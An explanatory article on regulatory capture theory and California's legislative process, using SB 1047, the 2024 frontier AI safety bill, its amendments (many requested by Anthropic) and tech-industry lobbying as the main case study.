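# Regulatory capture and technology company lobbying over AI legislation: California's SB 1047 and after

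## What regulatory capture means and how a California bill becomes law

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers public rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and banks. In the argument over artificial intelligence (AI), people use it for two nearly opposite complaints. One is that technology companies use money and expertise to stop or weaken laws that would protect the public. The other is that the largest AI developers want demanding laws because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Both complaints came up over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Judging either complaint requires a definition strict enough to exclude some cases, and knowledge of where in the legislative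 process a bill can be changed or stopped.

Lobbying is paid effort to influence officials' decisions. American law allows it and requires lobbyists to disclose part of it. A company that pays someone to explain why a bill is unworkable is lobbying, and so is an advocacy group that pays someone to argue for the same bill. Most lobbying is not capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, a bad law that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is a firm persuading legislators not to make a real mistake. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, since firms know things about their systems that officials do not.

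### Capturing a regulator and capturing a legislature

The older literature on regulatory capture is mostly about agencies. Scholars often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) point out that the letter proves little, because it records a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter and is no evidence of what the Commission later did.

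Legislative capture is capture that occurs when a law is written or blocked, before any regulator exists. Carpenter and Moss list how interest groups influence legislators: blocs of votes, campaign contributions, volunteer labour, networks, information, and perhaps the hint of a future job. Success at this stage can last, because an agency will find it hard to correct a statute that already favours the industry. The fight over SB 1047 was of this kind because it concerned whether there would be a law at all.

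Carpenter and Moss think that loosening rules is less likely to count as capture when an elected body does it than when an agency does, because voters can repeatedly approve or punish what legislators do. An appointed official who quietly stops enforcing a statute does not face voters in this way. People who allege capture of legislatures tend to overlook this difference.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

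The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry can use the state's unique power to coerce to obtain cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or legally enforced price-fixing. Cash is often the least useful of these to existing firms, because it attracts new entrants who share it. Stigler's example of a barrier was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

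The evidence in the article is more modest than that sentence. Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. He predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed badly over distance) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules in Texas and Louisiana were clearer evidence of railway influence. Both states capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and at 14,000 if it served only one and so did not compete with the train. Stigler also tested when states began to license occupations such as barbers and lawyers, but called the results "not robust". A retrospective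 in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article.

ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's explanation of why the public puts up with this to another economist, Mancur Olson, and his book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it as one person would, contrary to what people had assumed. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, and one member's help makes no visible difference, so a rational member leaves the work to others. Because everyone reasons the same way, nothing happens, even if they all agree on the goal.

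An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of five firms $20 million and would be worth $5 to each of California's 39 million residents. The total cost is $100 million and the total benefit is $195 million, so the state as a whole gains $95 million. Suppose also that a $1 million campaign can raise or lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

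| | Firms | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 5 | 39 million |
| Stake of each one | $20 million | $5 |
| What a ten-point shift is worth to each one | $2 million | 50 cents |
| What it is worth to the whole group | $10 million | $19.5 million |

A single firm doubles its money by paying for the whole campaign, even if the other four contribute nothing. The residents have nearly twice as much at stake in total and could match the campaign for under three cents each. But no single resident's three cents will decide the outcome, collecting each contribution would cost more than it brings in, and reading the bill takes an evening. So the firms fight the bill, and most residents never hear about it.

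Olson added that small groups act, but tend to do less than would suit them jointly. If one of five equal firms pays for a campaign, it bears the full cost but gets only a fifth of the gain. When one member has far more at stake than the rest, it tends to bear most of the cost. Large groups can also organise if they can compel members to contribute or sell them a separate benefit, with lobbying as a by-product. Olson largely set aside charities, which his theory did little to explain. This gap matters for AI because donors fund some of the groups that press for safety laws. A donor with strong views can act, or claim to act, for 39 million Californians who would not organise themselves.

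If the rule were worth $2 to each resident instead of $5, the total benefit would fall to $78 million, below the $100 million cost, and the state would be better off without the rule. The firms would have the same amount at stake, so they would hire the same lobbyists and run the same campaign. An observer who saw only the lobbying could not tell whether the rule would benefit the state.

In Stigler's account, firms wanted regulation because it kept out competitors. Carpenter and Moss observe that complaints in recent decades have mostly been about the opposite, which they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules made weaker or enforced less than the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped state mortgage laws from applying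 to the institutions they supervised. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators who say "capture" when discussing AI mean Stigler's version, while most of the policy experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

### Money, information and outlook

Influence can work through an official's self-interest. Bribery is the crude form, and lawful forms include campaign contributions, the prospect of a well-paid job, and the threat of a well-funded opponent at the next election. Stigler had this kind of influence in mind, and it is the easiest to document because disclosure laws cover some of it.

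Regulatory capture can also work through what officials know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions that it must take into account. Capture can also occur when officials have too little information. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article arguing against special statutes for new technologies, Dickinson (2026) writes that officials often lack technical staff, and that even good technical staff do not know how a firm deploys its systems or weighs its trade-offs. Officials therefore ask the firms, whose answers may be accurate and still favour rules that the firms already meet.

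The third channel is a shared outlook, which the law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls cultural capture. Kwak argues that before the 2008 crisis, the financial industry convinced American regulators that deregulation served the public, and did not simply buy them. In a summary that ProMarket published, he says officials lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social circle. The mechanism is plausible but very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "completely" concedes this, because any regulatory decision has several sufficient causes and nobody keeps data on whose children go to school together. Lists of mechanisms do not prove capture either. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), sort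 27 mechanisms for the AI industry and state that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition against what they saw as a habit of easy diagnosis. Capture, for them, means that regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

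- what the public interest required, in a form that someone else could prove wrong;
- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry intended the move and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They acknowledge that this standard is hard to meet. They name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but say that even there proof of the industry's causal role "remains elusive". They accept that their standard will miss some real capture because they think false alarms are the more common error.

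By this test, "industry lobbied and the bill died" establishes very little. It leaves out the public interest, and the bill may have been a bad one, like the $2 version of the invented rule. It shows that firms wanted an outcome and that the outcome occurred, but not that they caused it. Bills also die because they cost too much, because other groups object, because a governor has his own doubts, or because legislatures are built to make new law difficult. A motive doesn't prove capture, and Carpenter and Moss quote the crime novelist P. D. James on this point: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Showing that firms benefited doesn't prove it either. The economist Roger Noll, whom they also quote, pointed out that every regulation moves money from someone to someone, so a search for winners always succeeds.

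The hardest part is defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss mention the settled choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but don't choose between them. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical shortcut, which is to ask whether an agency has departed from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That test works for agencies, but a bill that never became law provides no such statute, so a critic has to argue directly that the public needed the bill. Reasonable people will disagree about that, and when Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals. Hindsight is also of limited help because, as Kwak notes, a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, just as a failed gamble in football does not prove that the team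 should have punted.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which special interests reduce a rule's value but the public is still better off with it than without it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly different one. A law that lobbyists have cut back can therefore be partly captured and still worth having. The definition uses "industry" only for convenience. Unions and activists can also shift rules towards what they value more than the public does, and accusing them of capture requires the same three kinds of evidence.

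### From idea to law in Sacramento

California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, and works in two-year sessions. Bills often begin outside the legislature. Usually, according to California Globe, a group or a legislator suggests a law, a member of either house agrees to author it, and lawyers at the Office of Legislative Counsel draft the text. In Sacramento, the member who carries a bill is its author, and an outside organisation that proposed it is its sponsor. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the member.) Each member may introduce only 35 bills a session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

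A committee cannot act on a new bill until 30 days after it is introduced and printed. The bill then goes to one or more policy committees, which consider its substance. The Senate has more than 20 of these committees and the Assembly has more than 30. Supporters and opponents send letters and speak at hearings, and the committee may amend the bill before voting. To pass, a bill needs a majority of the committee's whole membership. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, and legislators can help stop a bill without going on record against it.

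According to *CA Legislative Explainer* by the lobbyist and law lecturer Chris Micheli (2024), a bill that Legislative Counsel has marked "fiscal" normally goes next to the Appropriations Committee of the house considering it. The committee can place the bill on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that it holds and decides together. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group in Sacramento, gives the threshold as $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on the fund that would pay. Even a bill that sets up a small new office will usually cross it.

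Twice a year, each Appropriations Committee goes through the hundreds of bills on its suspense file and announces the result for each. It sends some to the floor, often with amendments, and holds the rest, which are then dead for the year. These decisions are supposed to be based on cost, but the California Budget & Policy Center reports that chairs typically do not explain in public why one bill advances and another stops. A bill can therefore be narrowed or killed in minutes, often with no reason given in the official record. Anyone arguing for or against a claim of capture has to look elsewhere for evidence of whether an industry caused the change, in letters, interviews or a comparison of the text before and after.

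On the floor, an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, again counted against the full membership. Bills that raise taxes or take effect at once need two-thirds. A bill that passes one house starts over in the other, with new policy committees, a second Appropriations Committee and another floor vote. If the second house amends it, the first must vote again to concur. Much of this happens in August, in the last weeks of the session. CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022) describes how many bills receive significant amendments just as the suspense-file votes fall due. Few people outside the Legislature, other than paid lobbyists, can keep up with text that changes that fast.

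A Senate bill that the Assembly amends must pass at least seven votes to reach the governor: policy committee, Appropriations and floor in each house, then concurrence. Its opponents can stop it by winning any one of them. If a bill had a 90% chance of passing each vote (another invented number, and a generous one) and the votes were independent, it would reach the governor a little under half the time. This favours whoever wants the law to stay as it is. For a new technology with few laws of its own, that will often be the industry, whether or not it has captured any officials.

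The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law by doing nothing. The City of Cupertino's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California* gives the usual deadline as 12 days, or 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session. The legislature then has 60 days to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). The California Budget & Policy Center calls overrides "extremely rare", even though some bills pass with large majorities. In practice, a veto ends a bill, so a company that has lost every vote in both houses can still defeat the bill by persuading the governor.

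## What SB 1047 would have required and how amendments narrowed it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. By the time it reached Governor Newsom, Wiener and two Assembly committees had rewritten much of it. At least one AI company had requested changes in a detailed, dated letter, which can be compared with the amendments.

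### What the final text required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the numbers of operations by regulation each year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

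The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

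Before training a model, a developer would have needed protections against theft and misuse and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It could choose the protocol's contents, but would have had to take reasonable care that they were adequate, follow the protocol, and publish it with only trade secrets and other sensitive material removed.

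Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The developer also had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours.

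SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to take safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing those who did. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and to warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

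For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. Under the bill, a group of experts would also have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but that part would take effect only if funded in a later budget.

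### Which companies it would have covered

The bill probably covered no existing model when the Legislature voted. In the bill analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of the threshold computation to train. Wiener told the committee that, as far as he knew, models of the size he had in mind did not yet exist.

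Only a few rich companies were likely to cross the bill's threshold soon. Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic and other large frontier labs" and largely exempt smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta were the other obvious candidates. The bill also covered large cloud providers through its rule on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

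Small companies objected to the bill's indirect effects. At a hearing on 18 June, a representative of a San Diego weather-forecasting firm testified against it (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). The witness conceded that the firm's own model "would not be covered", but feared that a large model the firm had built on might be shut down because someone else misused it.

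### The votes

The bill took less than seven months to pass the legislature. The first vote listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) was in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 6 May and later released it, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee heard it on 18 June, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July.

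The Assembly Appropriations Committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, took up SB 1047 on 15 August. The suspense file held 315 bills when Wicks opened the hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the committee voted 11–3 to release the bill with major amendments. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

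### What an amendment buys

An outside group can get a bill amended only by persuading its author, or a committee that can refuse to pass the bill without the change. Groups usually ask for amendments by taking a conditional position. At the June hearing, the position of BSA, a trade association for software companies, was "opposed unless amended", and that of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was "support if amended". In exchange for changing the text, the author gets a supporter or has one fewer opponent.

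Committees have more bargaining power because they control a vote that the bill needs. Wiener opened his June presentation by accepting everything the privacy committee wanted. He had also agreed to work on further changes, including a new enforcement scheme, which he would draft with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The privacy committee's staff then called the result "a strong framework for effective oversight". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the bill's main business opponent, said at the same hearing that the changes were the most substantial so far but did "very little" to address its fundamental concerns.

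Anthropic (2024) made its offer in a letter to Wicks, whose committee could hold the bill without explanation, and copied it to Wiener. It sent the letter on 23 July, three weeks before the suspense hearing, and asked for six main changes and nine minor ones. Anthropic said it would support the bill if the Legislature made all of them, but "may or may not" support it if the Legislature made only some. The company had a direct commercial interest because it expected the bill to cover its models and already had a safety policy of the kind the bill would require.

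Wiener accepted roughly half of Anthropic's requests, and the company gave the bill qualified support. In its August letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The letter still helped Wiener because a company that would have to obey the law was telling the governor that compliance was feasible.

Other opponents gave him very little in return. Meta's state policy manager had already called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. In a follow-up letter four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems". Votes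 against the bill in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August version required less of developers in most respects. Opposition had grown over the summer, so the bill might have done worse without the concessions, but there is little sign that they won over anyone except Anthropic.

AB 2930, another bill from the same session, failed despite its author's concessions. Written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, it covered automated tools that help make important decisions about people. Legislators limited it in committee to employment decisions, and it was then withdrawn. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, called it "defanged". The narrowing removed most of the situations in which AB 2930 would have protected people, whereas SB 1047's amendments kept its subject and mostly changed how strict the duties were and who would enforce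 them.

### The text before and after

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the earliest committee study of the bill, describes the version of 20 March. The table compares that version with the final text. For the August amendments, the table relies partly on Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, which had reason to present the changes as improvements.

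| Subject | Version of 20 March | Final text | Who wanted the change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Wiener, answering fears for startups | Narrower |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | No | Assembly privacy committee, after a CalChamber complaint | Defect fixed, duty widened |
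| Outside audits | Optional accreditation scheme | Compulsory every year from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee | Stronger |
| Safety protocol | Sent to a state agency | Published with redactions | Anthropic | Stronger |
| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capability | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic, academics | Clearer and weaker |
| State overseer | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency with a nine-member board | Anthropic; CalChamber objected to its powers | Simpler and weaker |
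| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement | Anthropic | Slightly weaker |
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Only for an imminent threat | Anthropic, in part | Weaker |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Dropped | Anthropic; startups and larger companies | Weaker on competition |

The change in the first row could have left some capable models uncovered. If a developer had used a more efficient method to train a model as capable as its rivals' with 5 × 10^25 operations, the March version would have covered it because of its performance. The final text would have covered it only if the state lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations and the computing had cost more than $100 million. The privacy committee's staff noted that the Legislature might have to pass another law if the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved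 dangerous. The cost threshold would, however, have let small companies check their budgets to see whether they fell below it.

### Amendments that made the bill stricter

The privacy committee's amendments in June expanded developers' duties, an exception to the bill's general narrowing. Earlier versions let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that its model had no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber rightly called this a catch-22, since there was no model to test at that stage. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, which left CalChamber's members with more to do, because every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

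The committee also closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted "derivative" models from most of the bill's requirements and counted exact copies as derivatives. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. In addition, the committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer still controlled. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, had long wanted this change. It fixed a real defect with little loss of safety, because developers could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

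The bill's audit requirements changed twice. In June the committee made audits compulsory from 2028 and required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text moved the start date up to 2026, and Calvin lists binding state rules for auditors and fines for dishonest ones among the August changes. But the final text also dropped the certificate requirement, so an auditor's report that a developer was breaking the law would not by itself have stopped a release.

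### The attorney general's power to act before harm

Anthropic's most important request concerned enforcement before any harm had occurred. The company wanted the law to punish catastrophes and let developers work out how to avoid them. The July version of the bill let the state seek large fines from a developer whose safety protocol fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the bill and state agencies would prescribe the wrong ways to prevent a catastrophe, because the science was so new. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a similar protocol and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product.

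The final text lets the attorney general sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The requirement of harm or an imminent threat applies to the fine. Anthropic read the text the same way, and complained in August that injunctions before harm were "still a vector for overreach". News reports described the change loosely, with limits that the final text does not contain. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and Consumer Watchdog wrote that even a court order would have to wait until after an event.

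As the bill stood in March, a court could order a model shut down or deleted only in response to harm or an imminent risk, according to the Senate analysis, which mentions no such condition for fines. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion and left injunctions to ordinary California law. Calvin notes that courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

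Under the March version of the bill, a developer that released a covered model without writing a protocol risked a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, even if no harm followed. Under the final text, if no harm followed and the public was not in imminent danger, the attorney general could ask a judge to order the developer to write a protocol and could recover legal costs, but could not fine the developer. On fines, the Legislature went further in the industry's direction than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's July letter would have kept enforcement before harm for companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that lied about it.

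This amendment weakened the duty more than any other. Anthropic's serious argument about immature science supports not fining a company for choosing the wrong tests, but it doesn't support letting a company skip the protocol without a fine. Punishment after the event is also a limited deterrent. A critical harm could mean $500 million of damage or more, while the first fine on a $100 million model could not exceed $10 million. Most of the deterrent would have come from lawsuits for damages, which deter only a company that expects to survive and be able to pay.

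### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Amendments weakened the legal standard twice. Under the March text, a developer seeking the exemption would have had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was hazardous. By June, the bill would have required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. In August, this became "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which means the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances.

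The three phrases sound alike but set different standards. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to be fairly confident that its model is safe, whereas a developer that ran sensible tests has met the standard of reasonable care even if it remains unsure. Calvin defends the change on the grounds that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Courts have also applied reasonable care for centuries, while reasonable assurance was less familiar. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that the change probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty. That seems right, so the amendment both fixed a problem in the bill and conceded something to its opponents.

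Brookings also suggests that Wiener dropped the stricter "reasonable assurance" standard partly because of a misunderstanding. Academic critics had read the phrase as a demand for near-certainty, although the bill ruled out that reading.

At Anthropic's request, the August text also listed factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care, including the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. This would have given companies a reason to write good protocols, and it made the industry's own practice part of the standard. The comparison would have suited companies that already had a policy. It would also have helped expose a laggard if its rivals took safety seriously, but would have revealed little if they all did little.

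### The Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty

The March version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety standards, published anonymised incident reports and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Anthropic objected that the division's mandate was broad and vague, and that its staff would lack experience of building frontier models. CalChamber disliked its power to change the thresholds. In August Wiener removed the division and gave three of its jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors.

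Removing the division addressed a reasonable worry about a regulator with wide discretion, and it eliminated the risk that companies would capture the division. But it also removed the only specialist staff whose job would have been to read what developers submitted. Protocols and incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, whose lawyers would have had to find technical help elsewhere, and officials without such help tend to ask the companies. The bill kept some protection against capture in the Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations. One of its nine members was to come from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

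The perjury penalty attracted more attention than its effect warranted. Perjury means swearing to a statement one knows is false, so an executive who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would have faced no criminal charge under any version of the bill. Anthropic listed the removal of criminal penalties among its minor requests. Calvin points out that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The amendment removed a personal threat that might have made a signing officer read more carefully, but it kept the duty to tell the truth.

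### Fine-tuning and prices

The privacy committee had pointed out in June how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. Anthropic proposed that a fine-tuned model should count as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The August text adopted the $10 million threshold but not the 10% one.

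This protected small companies that adapt other people's models, but it also seems to have left a gap. The final text defines a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remains responsible, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy altered for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court might have closed this gap, since the original developer still owed duties for the original model. Nothing in Calvin's account suggests that anyone intended the gap, and it may have been a drafting error, since a committee rewrote the bill two weeks before the session ended.

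The pricing rule would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices, which had little to do with preventing catastrophe. In June, Wiener had defended it as a way to give startups "a shot at actually accessing this compute". Anthropic asked him to delete it, arguing that it was unrelated to safety and might disturb the market. Anthropic also sells access to its models and would have had to obey the rule. According to Calvin, startups complained about the draft too, so the rule may have been badly written. Even so, this is the amendment that most clearly matches a large developer's commercial interest and has the least apparent safety justification.

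### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

The August text met three of Anthropic's six main requests in substance. It removed the Frontier Model Division and the uniform pricing requirement, and it listed factors for judging reasonable care. It partly met the request on enforcement before harm occurs. It did not meet the other two, keeping the identity checks on cloud customers and most of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic's smaller requests included extending the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days and deleting the open-ended category of "other grave harms", but the bill changed neither.

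Wiener acknowledged the connection in a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". A written request, a matching change and Wiener's acknowledgement are together better evidence of influence than most claims of capture have.

The evidence doesn't show that each change happened because Anthropic asked for it. Wiener had promised the privacy committee a new enforcement scheme in June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter. The company's drafting is clearest in the reasonable-care factors and the $10 million figure, which closely follow its proposals. Such influence also isn't capture unless the changes harmed the public, and some, like publishing the protocols, plainly made the bill stronger.

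### Whether the amendments gutted the bill

Wiener maintained that the bill could "advance both innovation and safety", and its supporters had called it light-touch from the start. The privacy committee's staff had described basic risk assessment before release as the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. On this view, the amendments removed provisions the bill could do without. The final text supports much of that claim, since a developer would still have had to write and publish a protocol, test its models, submit to audits, report incidents and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

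Critics of the amendments disagreed about what was wrong with them. Consumer Watchdog thought Wiener had watered the bill down, but conceded that its framework was intact. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, called the changes "more about optics than substance". He told the Los Angeles Times that they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. Consumer Watchdog's complaint is strongest on fines, because the amendments removed the state's main means of punishing a careless developer before an accident. Wald's complaint fits the text less well, since the $10 million threshold and the narrower shutdown duty both addressed open-source complaints. But he was right that developers who released their models openly would still have been responsible for some of what other people did with them.

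## Paid lobbying in Sacramento and Washington, and what the records show

Anthropic's July 2024 letter is the best-documented case of a company changing SB 1047's text, yet Anthropic reported no lobbying expenses in California that year. Its first California lobbying expenses came in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, a republished CalMatters analysis. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in the three months when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, but about nine-tenths of that went to a fight over a different issue. So a company's total lobbying spending is a poor guide to its influence on any one bill.

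### What a company buys

A company can put lobbyists on its own staff or hire a lobbying firm that serves many clients. Either way, it pays for people who know the legislature's calendar and can get meetings. It can also pay a trade association, which speaks and lobbies for its member companies jointly. Members share the cost, and the association can take an unpopular position without any of them having to sign it.

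In 2026, California's legislature was considering seven bills on the electricity, water and environmental effects of AI data centres. State filings did not show Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft lobbying legislators directly on the subject, according to a CalMatters analysis that Local News Matters republished in August. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed nearly all of the bills and spent only about $60,000 in the first half of the year. A lawyer for The Utility Reform Network, a group on the other side, called such associations "a mouthpiece for the tech industry".

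Companies also pay to have voters contact legislators. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website against SB 1047 with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Television and social media advertising can also prompt voters to contact legislators, but it costs far more.

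Personal contacts are harder to put a dollar value on. The term "revolving door" refers to people moving between government and the businesses that lobby it, taking their knowledge and friendships with them. A politician's trusted adviser can be as useful to a company as a former official. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers to lobby against SB 1047. The article attacks the firm's campaign, but the hire makes sense for a firm hoping for a veto. Days before the veto, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Public records don't show whether the adviser was ever on such a call.

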